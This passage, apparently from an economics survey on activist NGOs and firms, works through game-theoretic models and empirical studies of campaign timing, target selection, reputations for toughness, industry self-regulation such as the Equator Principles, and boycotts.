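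Heyes and Oestreich (2017), in *The Optimal NGO Chief*, ask more generally what sort of leader a donor should want. They begin by suggesting that Schelling's remark may explain why mild-mannered people give money to Greenpeace. In their model, a regulator inspects firms, and the activist stirs up public anger at those the regulator catches. The donor chooses how much weight the activist's leader will put on the costs to business.

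The best leader for donors depends on how easily the public is roused. When the public is hard to rouse, more anger leads the regulator to inspect more, and donors do best with a leader at least as green as themselves. When the public is easy to rouse, more anger leads the regulator to inspect less. A deep-green donor then prefers a leader who is friendlier to business, because the regulator takes over some of the work and the activist saves money. When the public is somewhere in between, deep-green donors want a leader milder than themselves, and business-friendly donors want one who is greener.

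This mechanism differs from Schelling's because the leader's character is meant to influence the regulator more than the firm. Firms in the model decide whether to comply before the regulator and the activist act, yet the regulator and the activist choose their efforts as if those efforts could still affect compliance. This in effect assumes that firms believe the threat, so the model cannot be used to test whether a zealot would make it believable.

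### First visibility, then influence

Activists may get firms to take them seriously by timing their campaigns to attract press attention. In *NGO Activism* (2024, revised January 2026), Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith study 2,512 campaigns by 731 groups against 523 US firms between 2010 and 2021. Campaigns are five to six times more likely in the week of a firm's annual shareholder meeting than at other times. The press is paying attention that week, but it is too late to change many votes because most shareholders vote in advance.

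Fioretti and colleagues compare campaigns launched at different times before a shareholder meeting, controlling for differences between firms and issues. They count a shareholder proposal as successful if it passes or if its sponsor withdraws it, usually because the firm has made a commitment. A campaign on the proposal's issue two or six months before the meeting raises the chance of success by about 15 percentage points. Proposals that reach a vote receive 24 percent support on average, and a campaign three months before the meeting adds nearly 7 percentage points. When established groups campaign three to six months ahead, the firm's environmental and social ratings rise by about 2 percent over the following year.

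Campaigns at a firm's annual meeting have little effect on that year's proposals or the firm's ratings, but they bring young groups press coverage and donations. Groups tend to hold their first campaigns at the meeting and later ones further and further in advance.

The accompanying model explains this with two quantities, the public's awareness of the issue and its belief that the activist is credible. "Credible" here means able to rally shareholders, rather than willing to carry out a costly threat. A campaign at the meeting raises awareness. An earlier campaign gets less attention but can sway votes, and its success or failure shows shareholders what the activist can do. When belief in the activist's credibility is below some threshold, every activist campaigns at the meeting. Above it, only those who can rally shareholders switch to early campaigns.

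I trust the broad contrast between early and late campaigns more than the particular months, since an effect that appears at six months and two months but not steadily in between may partly be noise. The timing of Fashion Revolution's annual transparency index also supports the contrast. The campaign group published the index around 24 April, the anniversary of the Rana Plaza factory collapse, regardless of when firms held their meetings. Related proposals were 7 percentage points more likely to succeed when the index came out before the meeting.

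The evidence on how activists acquire credibility is weaker. In the model, they acquire it through successful early campaigns. In the data, an activist's past campaigns at meetings make its current campaign more effective, by about 3.5 points for a typical difference in experience. The estimate for its other past campaigns is 2.6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from either zero or 3.5. Half of the groups in the sample ran only one campaign, so most of what we know about the later stages comes from a fairly small number of persistent groups.

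## Soft targets, hard targets and reputations for toughness

In the models, an activist with money for a campaign against only one firm usually picks a soft target, a firm more likely than others to concede to a given campaign. A hard target is less likely to concede.

A firm may be a soft target because the change would cost it little, because a campaign would hurt it badly, or because its managers partly agree with the activist. Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, quote Baron and Diermeier as expecting activists to target firms with prominent brands and firms "thought to be sympathetic". Baron and Diermeier also argue that an activist can damage a consumer-goods company's reputation more cheaply than an industrial supplier's.

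Baron and Diermeier formally define a soft firm more narrowly, as one with a high responsiveness p. In Baron's 2016 model, "soft" means vulnerable to a campaign. The formulas for the best campaign show that these are different properties. The table starts from a firm with p = 0.5 and changes one number at a time, keeping γ = 2 and α = 1.

| Firm | Reward | Threatened harm | Improvement demanded | Activist's net gain |
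|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (p = 0.5, η = 1, β = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Improvement costs the firm half as much (η = 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Harm costs the activist half as much (β = 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| More responsive (p = 0.75) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The firms in the first three rows all concede half the time. The activist demands the most that a responsive firm will accept, so a firm that can change more cheaply makes a bigger change but doesn't concede more often. The three firms would therefore look equally soft if softness were measured by how often campaigns succeed.

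If sympathetic managers value each unit of improvement at 0.5, their sympathy in effect halves their loss from conceding, as in the second row. If their sympathy only makes them less likely to refuse on principle, it raises p, as in the last row.

Softness raises the activist's gain, whatever its source. Baron and Diermeier add that activists prefer issues with strong public support and targets that would lose a lot in a fight. A firm's current practices make no difference in this example, because every unit of improvement is worth the same. If each further unit were worth less than the last, the activist would prefer the dirtier of two otherwise identical firms.

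### Many firms and many activists

In Baron's 2016 model, each firm chooses its practices before it knows whether an activist will appear. If one does, it looks at the practices and either accepts them or campaigns against the firm. Firms differ in how vulnerable they are to a campaign. Donors fund the activists, who may be moderate or radical, and radicals demand more than moderates.

In a simplified version of the model, each unit of improvement costs the firm 1 and is worth 1 to the activist, and a campaign costs the activist 2. A successful campaign forces the firm to meet the activist's standard, which is 10 for a moderate and 18 for a radical. If the chance of success is v and the firm already operates at x, a moderate expects to gain v(10 − x) from a campaign. It campaigns when this is more than 2, so the firm can prevent a campaign by operating at 10 − 2/v or better.

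| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Improvement that forestalls a moderate | Improvement that forestalls a radical |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 0 | 2 |
| 25% | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 14 |

The softest firms have to do the most to deter an activist, because an activist that expects to win is the hardest to put off. Moderates would leave the firm in the second row alone, but radicals threaten it because the prize is large enough to justify trying with a low chance of winning. The firm in the first row can ignore both groups. In Baron's model, too, the hardest firms simply maximise their profits.

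Forestalling is not always worth the money. Suppose that there are only moderates and that any campaign, won or lost, costs the firm 4 in disruption. A firm with a 25 percent chance of losing then expects a campaign to cost it 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. It will pay 2 to avoid this if the chance of an activist turning up is above 31 percent. The softer firm in the last row expects a campaign to cost it 9, but forestalling costs it 6, so it pays only if the chance is above 67 percent. Between those two figures, the softer firm takes the risk. (In Baron's model such a firm may still improve a little, because better practices lower the chance that a campaign succeeds.)

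Suppose there are 100 firms of each of these two types. If activists turn up at 30 percent of them, no firm has forestalled and there are 60 campaigns. At 50 percent there are 50 campaigns, all against the softer firms. At 70 percent every firm has forestalled and there are no campaigns. As long as neither type changes its behaviour, more activists mean more campaigns. In Baron's model firms vary continuously, and he finds that a stronger threat means fewer campaigns. A year with few campaigns could therefore mean that activists are weak or that they are strong.

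When activists visit 70 percent of the 200 firms, they reach 140, but all 200 have improved. Baron calls this effect leverage. A firm has to do enough to satisfy an activist who may never come. Safety in numbers weakens this leverage somewhat, because activists can't reach every firm and some firms will gamble on not being visited. Baron concludes that donors and activists have reason to maximise the number of firms under threat.

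Activists can get around a hard target by putting pressure on a softer company that does business with it. A logging company has few customers who would cut up a credit card in protest, but its bank has many, which is roughly how RAN came to target Citigroup. Baron describes campaigns against suppliers and distributors as an innovation that exposed a large new set of firms to private politics. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition*, a chapter in a book by Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, reaches a similar result with a different model. An activist may do best to target a consumer-facing company that cares a lot about its reputation, even when the companies in its supply chain are doing the damage.

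### Posing as a hard target

If activists prefer soft targets and threaten them with greater harm, a soft firm would like to look hard. Suppose half of all firms are soft, with p = 0.75, and half are hard, with p = 0.25. With the earlier numbers, an activist that can tell them apart threatens a harm of p/(1 − p), which is 3 for a soft firm and 1/3 for a hard one. As before, the firm's loss and the activist's average gain both equal this harm.

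If every firm now announces that it never gives in to pressure, the activist learns nothing from the announcement. It treats every firm as having p = 0.5 and threatens each with a harm of 1. Soft firms are better off by 2, and hard firms are worse off by 2/3 because they now face a threat designed partly for soft firms. The activist's average gain falls from 1.67 to 1, and so does the average improvement.

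The activist would like soft firms to admit that they are soft, but it can't credibly promise to go easy on those that do, because once it knew a firm was soft, it would want to threaten 3. Baron and Diermeier point out that this strengthens a firm's incentive to seem tough. The incentive also grows with the importance of the issue to the activist, and shrinks if harm is expensive to inflict.

Posing as hard usually costs a soft firm something, such as lawyers' fees or a needless quarrel over a small request. If the cost is less than 2, every soft firm poses, and if it is more than about 2.67, none does. Between those values, some do, and each one that poses makes the pose less convincing for the rest. At a cost of 2.4, a third of the soft firms pose, so a quarter of the firms that look hard are soft. The activist threatens firms that look hard with 0.6, so a soft firm saves 3 − 0.6 = 2.4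 by posing, which equals the cost.

A record of refusing is better evidence of toughness than an announcement. Suppose a firm faces one activist now and a different one later, who sees how the first campaign ended. Each time, a soft firm has a 75 percent chance of being responsive and a hard firm has a 25 percent chance. A concession raises the second activist's estimate of p, the probability that the firm is responsive, from 0.5 to 0.625, and a refusal lowers it to 0.375. The second activist therefore threatens 1.67 after a concession and 0.6 after a refusal. With a discount factor of 0.8, giving in to the first activist adds 0.85 to the firm's later losses. To get any concession, the first activist has to cut its demand from 2 to about 1.15, and its gain falls from 1 to about 0.15. A firm's concern for its record can thus protect it almost completely from the first activist, even if the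 firm is no harder than before.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, worked out the logic of such records for a different problem, explaining why a chain store might start a price war against the first rival to enter one of its markets. The war loses money, but later rivals who see it suspect that the chain is the kind that always fights. In the last section the activist was in the chain's position, punishing early refusals in order to impress later targets. Here the firm is in that position, and the activists are the rivals deciding whether to enter.

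The first numerical example shows how strong the effect can be. Conceding cost the firm 4 and enduring a campaign cost it 6, while the activist gained 10 from a concession and lost 2 from a wasted campaign. An activist that must launch its campaign before it hears the answer will stay away if it thinks the chance of refusal is above 5/6. Now suppose a series of activists consider the firm one at a time, each initially believing there is a 10 percent chance that the firm never concedes. By Kreps and Wilson's method, ignoring discounting, every activist stays away as long as at least 13 are still to come. (The probability needed to deter an activist is 5/6 raised to the number of activists remaining, and 5/6 to the thirteenth power is about 0.09.) An ordinary firm would refuse an early campaign, at an extra cost of 2, to keep later activists away.

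A reputation for toughness works differently against activists than against rivals considering entry. A rival either enters a market or stays out, whereas an activist with a divisible demand can ask a tough firm for less, so toughness makes campaigns smaller without preventing them. An activist that gives up on one firm may also target another, so one firm's reputation can expose other firms to campaigns. And while a price war only hurts the rival, a public fight with a famous company may bring an activist new members. Baron's 2016 model leaves out such reputations because it describes a new market in which neither firms nor activists have a record.

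The largest difference between resisting activists and fighting a new competitor is probably that resisting activists looks bad. A chain store's customers benefit from a price war, but customers may start to think less of a bank that holds out against a rainforest campaign for three years.

### Reputation as public esteem

Abito and colleagues use "reputation" to mean the public's beliefs and attitudes about a company, which may be inaccurate, rather than an estimate of some hidden type. Their model has three periods. In each one, the firm can spend money on good conduct, which makes a better reputation more likely in the next period, and the activist can spend money on damaging that reputation. The activist makes no demand and offers no settlement.

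The main assumption is that profits rise with reputation, but by less at each level. If profits are 0, 10, 16 and 19 at four successive levels of reputation, the steps up are worth 10, 6 and 3. If a chance x of moving up one level costs the firm 10x², its best choice of x is the value of the step divided by 20, which is 0.5 at the bottom level, 0.3 at the second and 0.15 at the third. In *Corporate Reputation and Social Activism*, the book-length version, Abito, Besanko and Diermeier describe firms with good reputations as coasting on them.

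An activist can stop the firm from coasting by knocking it back. A drop from the third level to the second doubles the firm's effort, from 0.15 to 0.3. A campaign can also raise effort before it does any damage. Without an activist, the firm at the third level puts in effort for the chance of gaining 3. If a campaign threatens to push it down a level, and good conduct would prevent the drop, the same effort protects 6, so the firm's best level of effort again doubles. *A Dynamic Model of Corporate Campaigns*, another chapter of the book, calls the extra effort self-insurance.

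In equilibrium the activist campaigns only in the first period. The firm stops investing in the last period because it has no future to invest for, so damaging its reputation then would achieve nothing. How profit rises with reputation matters even more than timing. If every step up in reputation were worth the same, the activist would not campaign at all. If each step were worth more than the last, the activist would want to help the firm build its reputation, because a better-regarded firm would then do more.

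The activist wants a firm that will respond to a loss of esteem by working to win it back. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* finds that, between firms in different industries, the activist tends to target the one with the weaker reputation or the one more sensitive to its reputation. In *Corporate Reputational Dynamics, Private Regulation, and Activist Pressure* (2016), Abito, Besanko and Diermeier distinguish criticism from confrontation, though each can partly replace the other. More patient or more passionate activists rely more on confrontation. They are also more likely to direct it at patient firms and at firms whose brands depend heavily on good citizenship.

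Citigroup's concession after the Enron and Grubman scandals fits this model fairly well. It also fits Baron's model if the scandals made a campaign more likely to succeed. A better test of the esteem model is whether companies with damaged reputations later behave better than others. Abito and colleagues cite a 2012 finding by Kotchen and Moon that companies known for irresponsibility tend to do more for social responsibility afterwards. The model predicts this, but companies with the worst records also have the most room to improve.

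### Whom activists target and who gives in

In *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (2009), Lenox and Eesley built a simple model of a campaign and tested it on environmental activism. Breitinger and Bonardi describe the sample as 552 campaigns against 273 American firms between 1988 and 2003. Activists were less likely to target smaller and less visible firms. According to Abito and colleagues, they also tended to choose firms with higher greenhouse gas emissions, which fits any model in which activists care most about the worst practices.

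A firm's wealth is harder to classify. Lenox and Eesley argued that activists should prefer poorer firms, because a firm with plenty of cash can pay for lawyers and public relations staff, which makes it harder to harm. Breitinger and Bonardi raised the opposing view that a rich firm can more easily afford what activists ask for. Wealth would then make a firm a harder target in one way and a softer target in the other, and we could not tell from a single estimate of its effect which of the two was at work.

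Breitinger and Bonardi studied everyday criticism in the media and on the internet, which they regard as an early stage of a campaign. They matched 8,054 criticisms from 2006 to 2009 to 451 of the world's largest companies. Companies with higher sales or a top-ranked brand were more likely to attract criticism. Listed companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which selects firms for good social and environmental performance, were also more likely to be criticized. This supports the idea that activists target sympathetic firms, but such firms also publish more about themselves that critics can use. In the same estimate, being in a consumer industry such as food or cars made no clear difference, which fits poorly with the claim that consumer companies are the easiest to harm.

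The most consistent finding is that activists prefer big, visible firms, but several theories predict this, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. A famous brand may be more vulnerable or more sensitive to public esteem, or it may just attract more attention. King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, point out that activist groups use corporations as public platforms to reach a wider audience. An activist with that aim might choose a famous firm even if it was very unlikely to concede.

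A more direct test needs a measure of how readily firms give in. In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) followed 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009 and scored their responses to shareholder proposals on social issues. They classed a firm as receptive if it mostly agreed to the proposals without a vote, and as resistant if it mostly asked the Securities and Exchange Commission for permission to exclude them.

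| Firm's record | Boycotts per year | Social proposals per year |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 0.22 | 1.46 |
| Neutral | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Receptive | 0.08 | 0.63 |

Resistant firms faced almost three times as many boycotts as receptive ones, which appears to contradict the models. But resistant firms were also larger and received more press coverage, and these averages adjust for neither. Boycotts are also a biased sample, because a firm that gives in quietly never faces one. Receptive firms faced more boycotts than neutral ones, as the models suggest, though they were also larger. Still, the table is evidence against the simple view that looking tough keeps activists away.

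Most boycott targets don't give in. McDonnell and colleagues found that 22.4 percent of the 210 boycotts in their sample ended in a concession, close to the 25 percent King had found in a separate sample. In 2006, Eesley and Lenox examined when firms concede. The Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *What drives firm response to stakeholders* (2014), a research brief on the same question, reports that firms have responded more to groups with greater financial assets and to requests on issues the public regards as legitimate. Both results match the models, in which a richer activist can threaten more harm and public support makes a campaign more likely to win.

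McDonnell and colleagues also found that softness changes over time. Firms that faced more challenges were more likely to start publishing a social responsibility report or to set up a board committee on the subject. Firms that made these apparently defensive moves became more receptive afterwards. On a scale from −1 (fights every proposal) to 1 (accepts every proposal), their scores rose by 0.23 relative to similar firms that had done neither, and most of the difference remained four years later. This is probably because reports give activists information to use, and committees contain directors who can be blamed.

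Nike spent years denying responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. After protests at more than 40 universities, it adopted a code of conduct in 1999, and over the next five years it audited its factories more than 600 times. In 2001 it introduced a report and a committee. Over two decades it conceded to all but two of its shareholders' social proposals.

In the toughness model, a firm that had become accommodating would attract more demands and have a reason to become tough again. McDonnell and colleagues mention some evidence that companies had begun to exclude more shareholder proposals. They suggest that firms that had opened up might be closing again because they had attracted so many requests.

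## Self-regulation before a campaign, and industry-wide standards

A firm can keep activists away by looking stubborn or by giving them part of what they want before they ask. This second approach is self-regulation, a costly change of practice that no law requires. It prevents a campaign if it comes early enough and goes far enough that the activist would no longer gain by campaigning.

### What it takes to be left alone

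Suppose first that the activist can commit to sparing any firm that has improved enough. Baron and Diermeier then need two conditions. The early change, to a level x̂, must be worth at least as much to the activist as its net gain G from the best campaign. It must also cost the firm no more than the threatened harm h, the firm's loss from a campaign:

v(x̂) − v(x₀) ≥ G and π(x₀) − π(x̂) ≤ h.

In the linear example, G is half of the campaign's expected benefit. The early change therefore has to be at least p/2 times the change the activist would have demanded, which is (r + h)/η. The firm will change by at most h/η. Some change satisfies both sides if p(r + h)/2 ≤ h, and substituting the formulas for the best reward and threat turns this into

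β/α ≤ (2 − p)/(1 − p),

where β and α measure how expensive harm and rewards are for the activist.

With the earlier numbers and p = 0.5, the activist would demand an improvement of 2, threaten a harm of 1 and gain 1 on average. An early improvement of 0.5 is also worth 1 to the activist, so it does not campaign, and the firm spends 0.5 to avoid losing 1. The early improvement is much smaller than the demand because a campaign would succeed only half the time and because the activist spends nothing on rewards and punishments. The two sides together gain 0.5, compared with zero from a campaign.

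The right-hand side of the condition is never below 2. It is 3 at p = 0.5 and 11 at p = 0.9, so forestalling fails only when harm is much more expensive to deliver than rewards. For example, if β is 4 and p is 0.5, the activist promises a reward of 1 and threatens a harm of only 0.25. It will give up its campaign only for an early change of at least about 0.31, but the firm won't go beyond 0.25. An activist that never threatens harm cannot get any early change, which is the remaining reason Baron and Diermeier give for why campaigns are mostly negative.

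The calculation makes the questionable assumption that the activist's estimate of p does not change when the firm improves early. If recalcitrant firms never improve on their own, an early improvement shows that the firm is responsive, and the activist would like to threaten responsive firms with greater harm.

### The hold-up problem

The problem is worse when the activist cannot commit. Its best reward and threat do not depend on x₀, the firm's starting point. If the firm improves by 0.5 before the campaign, the activist's best campaign is still a reward of 1, a threat of 1 and a demand for 2 more. The firm has then spent 0.5 and still loses 1, so it would have done better to wait. The firm therefore hesitates to improve, because the activist can treat the improvement as the new starting point. Baron and Diermeier call this a hold-up problem.

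A reputation for restraint can solve this problem, but firms have to offer a little extra. If every firm offers exactly 0.5, the activist gets 1 per firm whether it keeps its word or campaigns, so it gains nothing from a good reputation. If firms instead offer 0.625, the activist gets 1.25 per firm by keeping its word. Breaking its word gains it 1 now but loses it 0.25 on every later firm, assuming that firms still believe its threats. At a discount factor of 0.8, those later losses add up to exactly 1, which is just enough to make the activist keep its word.

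The problem is also smaller if the activist's demands have a limit, like the fixed standards in Baron's 2016 model. A signed settlement could also bind the activist, but a firm has no one to sign with if it self-regulates before any activist approaches it.

Lastly, the activist may move on to another firm. PETA worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years. According to *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, it ended the truce in 2009 because it felt the company was lagging behind Burger King and Wendy's. These rivals had gone further, though McDonald's had not gone backwards.

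### The race among targets

When an activist can run only one campaign, a firm can avoid it without satisfying the activist, as long as it is a less attractive target than another firm. Baron and Diermeier show that firms may then compete to improve so that they are left alone, and that this contest works like a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

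Suppose the activist will campaign against whichever of two firms pledges the smaller improvement, and that a campaign would cost the first firm 3 and the second 1. The firms keep raising their pledges until the second drops out at a cost of 1. The first then makes an improvement costing about 1, although it would have paid up to 3 to avoid a campaign.

If a campaign costs its target 1, as in the example with p = 0.5, the firms bid their pledges up to 1. The winner spends 1 on its improvement and the loser loses 1 in the campaign, so their combined losses are 2. They would have been 1 if neither firm had pledged anything. The activist needs no commitment here, because it can't afford a second campaign.

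The two firms would do much better by agreeing not to race. As long as they keep to the agreement, the activist's alternative is a single campaign with a net gain of 1. If the activist can commit, a joint improvement worth 1, or 0.25 from each firm, is enough to forestall the campaign. Baron and Diermeier conclude that the race gives an industry a reason to act collectively. Outsiders also have reason to be wary of a joint standard, since it may be a way for firms to do less.

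### A rule for everyone

Joint standards have a more respectable purpose when a firm that improves alone would lose customers. Suppose two firms compete, and a change costs each of them 1. A firm that changes alone loses another 4 in business to its rival. The activist threatens each firm that refuses with a harm of 3. The table shows the payoff to one of the firms.

| | Rival makes the change | Rival refuses |
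|---|---|---|
| Firm makes the change | −1 | −5 |
| Firm refuses | +1 | −3 |

If the activist targets only one firm, that firm refuses, because it would lose 5 by accepting and only 3 by refusing. Threatening both firms isn't enough by itself, because they face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. But both will accept a rule that binds them both, because each then loses 1 instead of 3. They would accept it even if the activist could campaign against only one of them, chosen at random, since each firm's average loss from refusing would then be 1.5.

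Without a common rule, the activist would need to threaten a harm of more than 5 to win, but with the rule a harm of 3 is enough. The firms' wish to act together helps the activist here, whereas it hurt the activist in the race.

A rule that takes effect only once everyone has signed removes the danger of going first. Maurer (2017), in *The New Self-Governance*, describes how large coffee companies, growers and activists negotiated a common code through "we'll join if you'll join" discussions.

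### Free riders and cheats

Firms still face the dilemma after they sign. In the example, a firm that openly leaves the scheme gains 2, moving from −1 to +1. A firm that stays in and cheats secretly gains 5, because it saves the cost of 1, takes 4 from its rival and escapes the activist's campaign. If inspectors catch half the cheats, the penalty has to be at least 10 to deter cheating. A campaign that costs an exposed cheat 3 is not enough, even if inspectors catch every cheat.

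After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the share prices of other American chemical companies fell too. The public couldn't tell careful firms from careless ones, so a firm could do little for its reputation by improving alone. In 1989 the industry's trade association started a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. For the first decade firms monitored themselves, and the association expelled no members.

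Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, summarises his and Andrew King's findings on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. A few large, cleaner firms joined, but dirtier firms were generally more likely to be members. Members did not cut their toxic emissions faster than non-members, and may have cut them more slowly. Dirty firms had the most to gain from membership, which made them look respectable while requiring almost nothing of them. Lenox also found some evidence that a core of firms will keep a programme going even though each would gain by leaving, so free riding need not destroy a scheme, though it may leave the scheme with little substance.

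Competition law makes penalties harder to design. Lenox notes that American firms may not jointly boycott a competitor, and that fines would probably worry the antitrust authorities. A firm that dislikes its punishment can also quit the scheme. Maurer writes that clothing manufacturers set up private tribunals during the Depression to punish shops for breaches of "business ethics", and that the Supreme Court condemned them in 1941 under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Nobody thinks the ruling outlawed every private standard, but its limits remain unclear.

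Firms have found some ways around the problem, including contracts. After the Rana Plaza collapse, more than 70 companies, mostly European brands, signed a legally binding accord on factory safety in Bangladesh. Most American retailers formed a voluntary alliance instead. Abito and colleagues point out that a voluntary agreement has to be self-enforcing, for example through the activist's threat to resume campaigning.

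Large buyers can also enforce a standard. When newspapers reported in the 1980s that tuna boats were killing dolphins, the biggest processor, StarKist, wrote a dolphin-safe standard with the activist group Earth Island and refused to buy any other tuna. Its two main competitors followed almost at once, and together the three had 84 percent of American canned tuna sales. Earth Island inspected boats and canneries. According to Maurer, the number of dolphins killed by fishing fell from 80,000 a year to 3,000 by 2007. He argues that such a scheme doesn't need every buyer, because all suppliers have to comply once the buyers outside it are too few to keep even one supplier in business. In the table, this means that a supplier that refuses now loses the business.

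### The Equator Principles

Project lending resembles the table fairly closely, because if one bank turns down a damaging dam, a rival may finance it. In the 1990s activists attacked banks over the Three Gorges Dam in China and later over an oil pipeline from Chad to Cameroon. Sarro (2012) recounts in *Do Lenders Make Effective Regulators?* that banks first responded with separate policies on single issues. In October 2002 representatives of nine banks met to discuss a common approach.

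RAN's campaign against Citigroup was then in its third year. On 4 June 2003, less than two months after the ceasefire, ten banks from seven countries announced the Equator Principles, a set of rules for managing the social and environmental risks of the projects they finance. *The Equator Principles* (2005) reports that the founders held about 30 percent of the world market for syndicated project loans and that the rules covered projects costing more than $50 million. Citigroup had a joint standard with its competitors seven months before it announced its own, more specific policy with RAN. The campaign was clearly one cause, but the banks had begun talking before its most aggressive phase.

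Membership of the Equator Principles had grown to 138 institutions in 38 countries by January 2023. Joining does not seem to have cost shareholders anything. *Banking on the equator* (2007) found no negative reaction to announcements of adoption, and *Sustainable Project Finance, the Adoption of the Equator Principles and Shareholder Value* (Eisenbach, Schiereck and colleagues, 2014) found that adopters' shares did unusually well. Both results are consistent with the principles saving banks from a costly campaign, but also with the principles requiring nothing of them.

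Evidence from loan contracts is more useful. Four of the largest American banks joined at different times, from Citigroup in June 2003 to J.P. Morgan in December 2006. In *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, Amiram, Gavious and colleagues compare each bank's ordinary commercial loans before and after it joined with loans from banks that joined later or never. After joining, banks wrote more environmental conditions into their contracts, and loans with such conditions were more likely to be renegotiated or terminated early. The borrowers paid lower interest margins and their environmental performance improved.

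Cleaner borrowers may have sought out these banks, but the result on interest margins holds for firms that borrowed from the same bank before and after it adopted the principles. Two larger limitations are that only four banks were adopters and that the loans studied were not the project loans for which the banks had written the principles.

Sarro is more pessimistic about enforcement for project loans. He thinks banks are good at setting standards and monitoring borrowers, because they know the business and already watch their projects closely. But a bank wants the project finished so that the loan is repaid, which makes its threat to withdraw from a half-built dam not very credible. An activist's threat is weak for the same reason when punishing a firm would also hurt the activist. Sarro proposes giving some of the enforcement to an independent ombudsperson who has no stake in the loan.

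In March 2024 Citigroup, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, the four banks whose entry Amiram and colleagues had studied, disappeared from the list of signatories to the Equator Principles. All four told Reuters that the principles would continue to inform their work (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*, 2024). The table would predict a joint exit if the penalty for leaving had fallen, since no bank wants to be the last of its close competitors still bound by a costly rule. That is only one possible reading, and Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024) lists Barclays, HSBC and Deutsche Bank among those that stayed.

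### Timber and clothing

The American timber industry wrote its joint standard without the activists who were pressing companies to join the Forest Stewardship Council, a certification body that environmental groups and forest businesses had founded together. A survey commissioned by the industry's trade association found that the industry had "a behavior problem", not a communications problem. *Forest Management Certification* (Sample 2000) reports that the association responded with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative and made its principles a condition of membership. A company that refused would lose the association's representation, the kind of penalty needed in the free-riding example.

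At first, though, companies vouched for their own compliance. They could later choose an outside audit, but the association's board kept the final say over the standard. In *Direct Targeting as an NGO Political Strategy*, Sasser, Prakash and colleagues (2006) used firm-level data to study why activists' pressure had not pushed American companies into the Forest Stewardship Council. They concluded that the companies were on hostile terms with the activists and wanted to keep control. This is the hold-up problem again, because a firm that joins a scheme its critics help to run gives them a say in what it must do next. Sample reports complaints that the Council was already tightening its standards so much that some certified companies might have to drop out.

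The initiative did not forestall the activists. The campaign group ForestEthics called it "a fake eco-label", according to Trellis's *Who's Peddling Pulp Fiction?*. Both schemes had earlier helped to sponsor a Meridian Institute comparison, *Comparative Analysis of the Forest Stewardship Council and Sustainable Forestry Initiative Certification*, which concluded that the industry's version might not cover the full range of environmental and social concerns. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs*, however, describes the two as very similar in many ways. Both judgements may be right, because the schemes grew more alike as they competed for the same landowners and customers, which would mean the industry conceded part of the demand it had first deflected.

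Clothing and shoe companies set up the Fair Labor Association with more moderate groups than the union-backed activists who led the campaign against sweatshops. A standard like this can split the opposition by satisfying the activists who ask for less and giving the firms respectable allies against those who ask for more. The wage gains at Nike's and Adidas's Indonesian suppliers suggest that the pressure had some effect, but they don't show how much was due to the association rather than to the campaigns or the companies' own codes. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* adds that the unions had reason to fund the radicals, who both won concessions and pushed companies to regulate themselves with the moderates.

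## Boycotts when customers can switch to a rival firm

When customers can easily switch to a rival, as Shell's German customers could by using other petrol stations, a boycott is easy to join, which helps the activist. Switching also turns the target's lost sales into extra sales for the rival. This only partly helps the activist, because it frightens the target but may also give the rival a reason to hope that the boycott continues.

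In *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018), an article for the London School of Economics, Egorov and Harstad argue mainly that activists can easily persuade customers to leave a firm with many close competitors. Such a firm also has thin profit margins, and customers who leave may never come back. They contrast Shell with Nestlé, which held out for more than a decade against boycotts over its marketing of infant formula. Nestlé is an awkward example for their argument, since shoppers can easily buy another company's chocolate.

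A boycott's effect depends largely on whether any rival meets the activist's demand. If none does, customers can go without the product, which hurts every firm in the industry, or switch from the target to another offender, which achieves nothing unless the target gives in.

### A large firm and a small one

Innes modelled an industry with two firms of unequal size, in which every customer buys one unit from one firm or the other. The activist wants as much of the output as possible to come from a cleaner but more expensive technology. Nobody has any private information. The game has four stages:

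1. The activist asks each firm in turn to pledge to use the clean technology.
2. It decides whether to prepare a boycott against a firm that has not pledged, and how much to spend on it.
3. The firms choose their technology, and the activist calls off the boycott if the target changes.
4. The firms set prices and customers buy.

A boycott makes customers feel as if each unit from the target costs h more. The target gives in when

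h ≥ e + w,

where e is the extra cost of making a unit cleanly and w is the cost per unit of repairing the damage to its name. A firm that pledges in advance pays only e. The required h does not depend on the firm's size, so the activist pays the same to convert either firm but wins more by converting the large one.

In a numerical example from Innes, rounded and rescaled here, the large firm serves 58 of 100 customers and the small firm serves 42. A firm that is clean while its rival is dirty loses about 3 customers because its costs are higher. The activist receives a payoff of 1 for each customer who gets a clean product.

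If neither firm has pledged, converting the large firm gains the activist 55. If the small firm has already pledged, the large firm has 61 customers and converting it gains 61. If the large firm has pledged, converting the small one gains only 45. The outcome depends on the cost of a boycott strong enough to convert a firm.

| Cost of a strong boycott | Who pledges | Boycott |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Both firms | None |
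| 50 | The large firm | Weak and lasting, against the small firm |
| 58 | The small firm | Strong and brief, against the large firm |
| 65 | Neither firm | None |

If the cost is 40, the activist would convert any firm that held out, so both firms pledge and save w. If the cost is 65, the activist would convert neither firm, so neither pledges.

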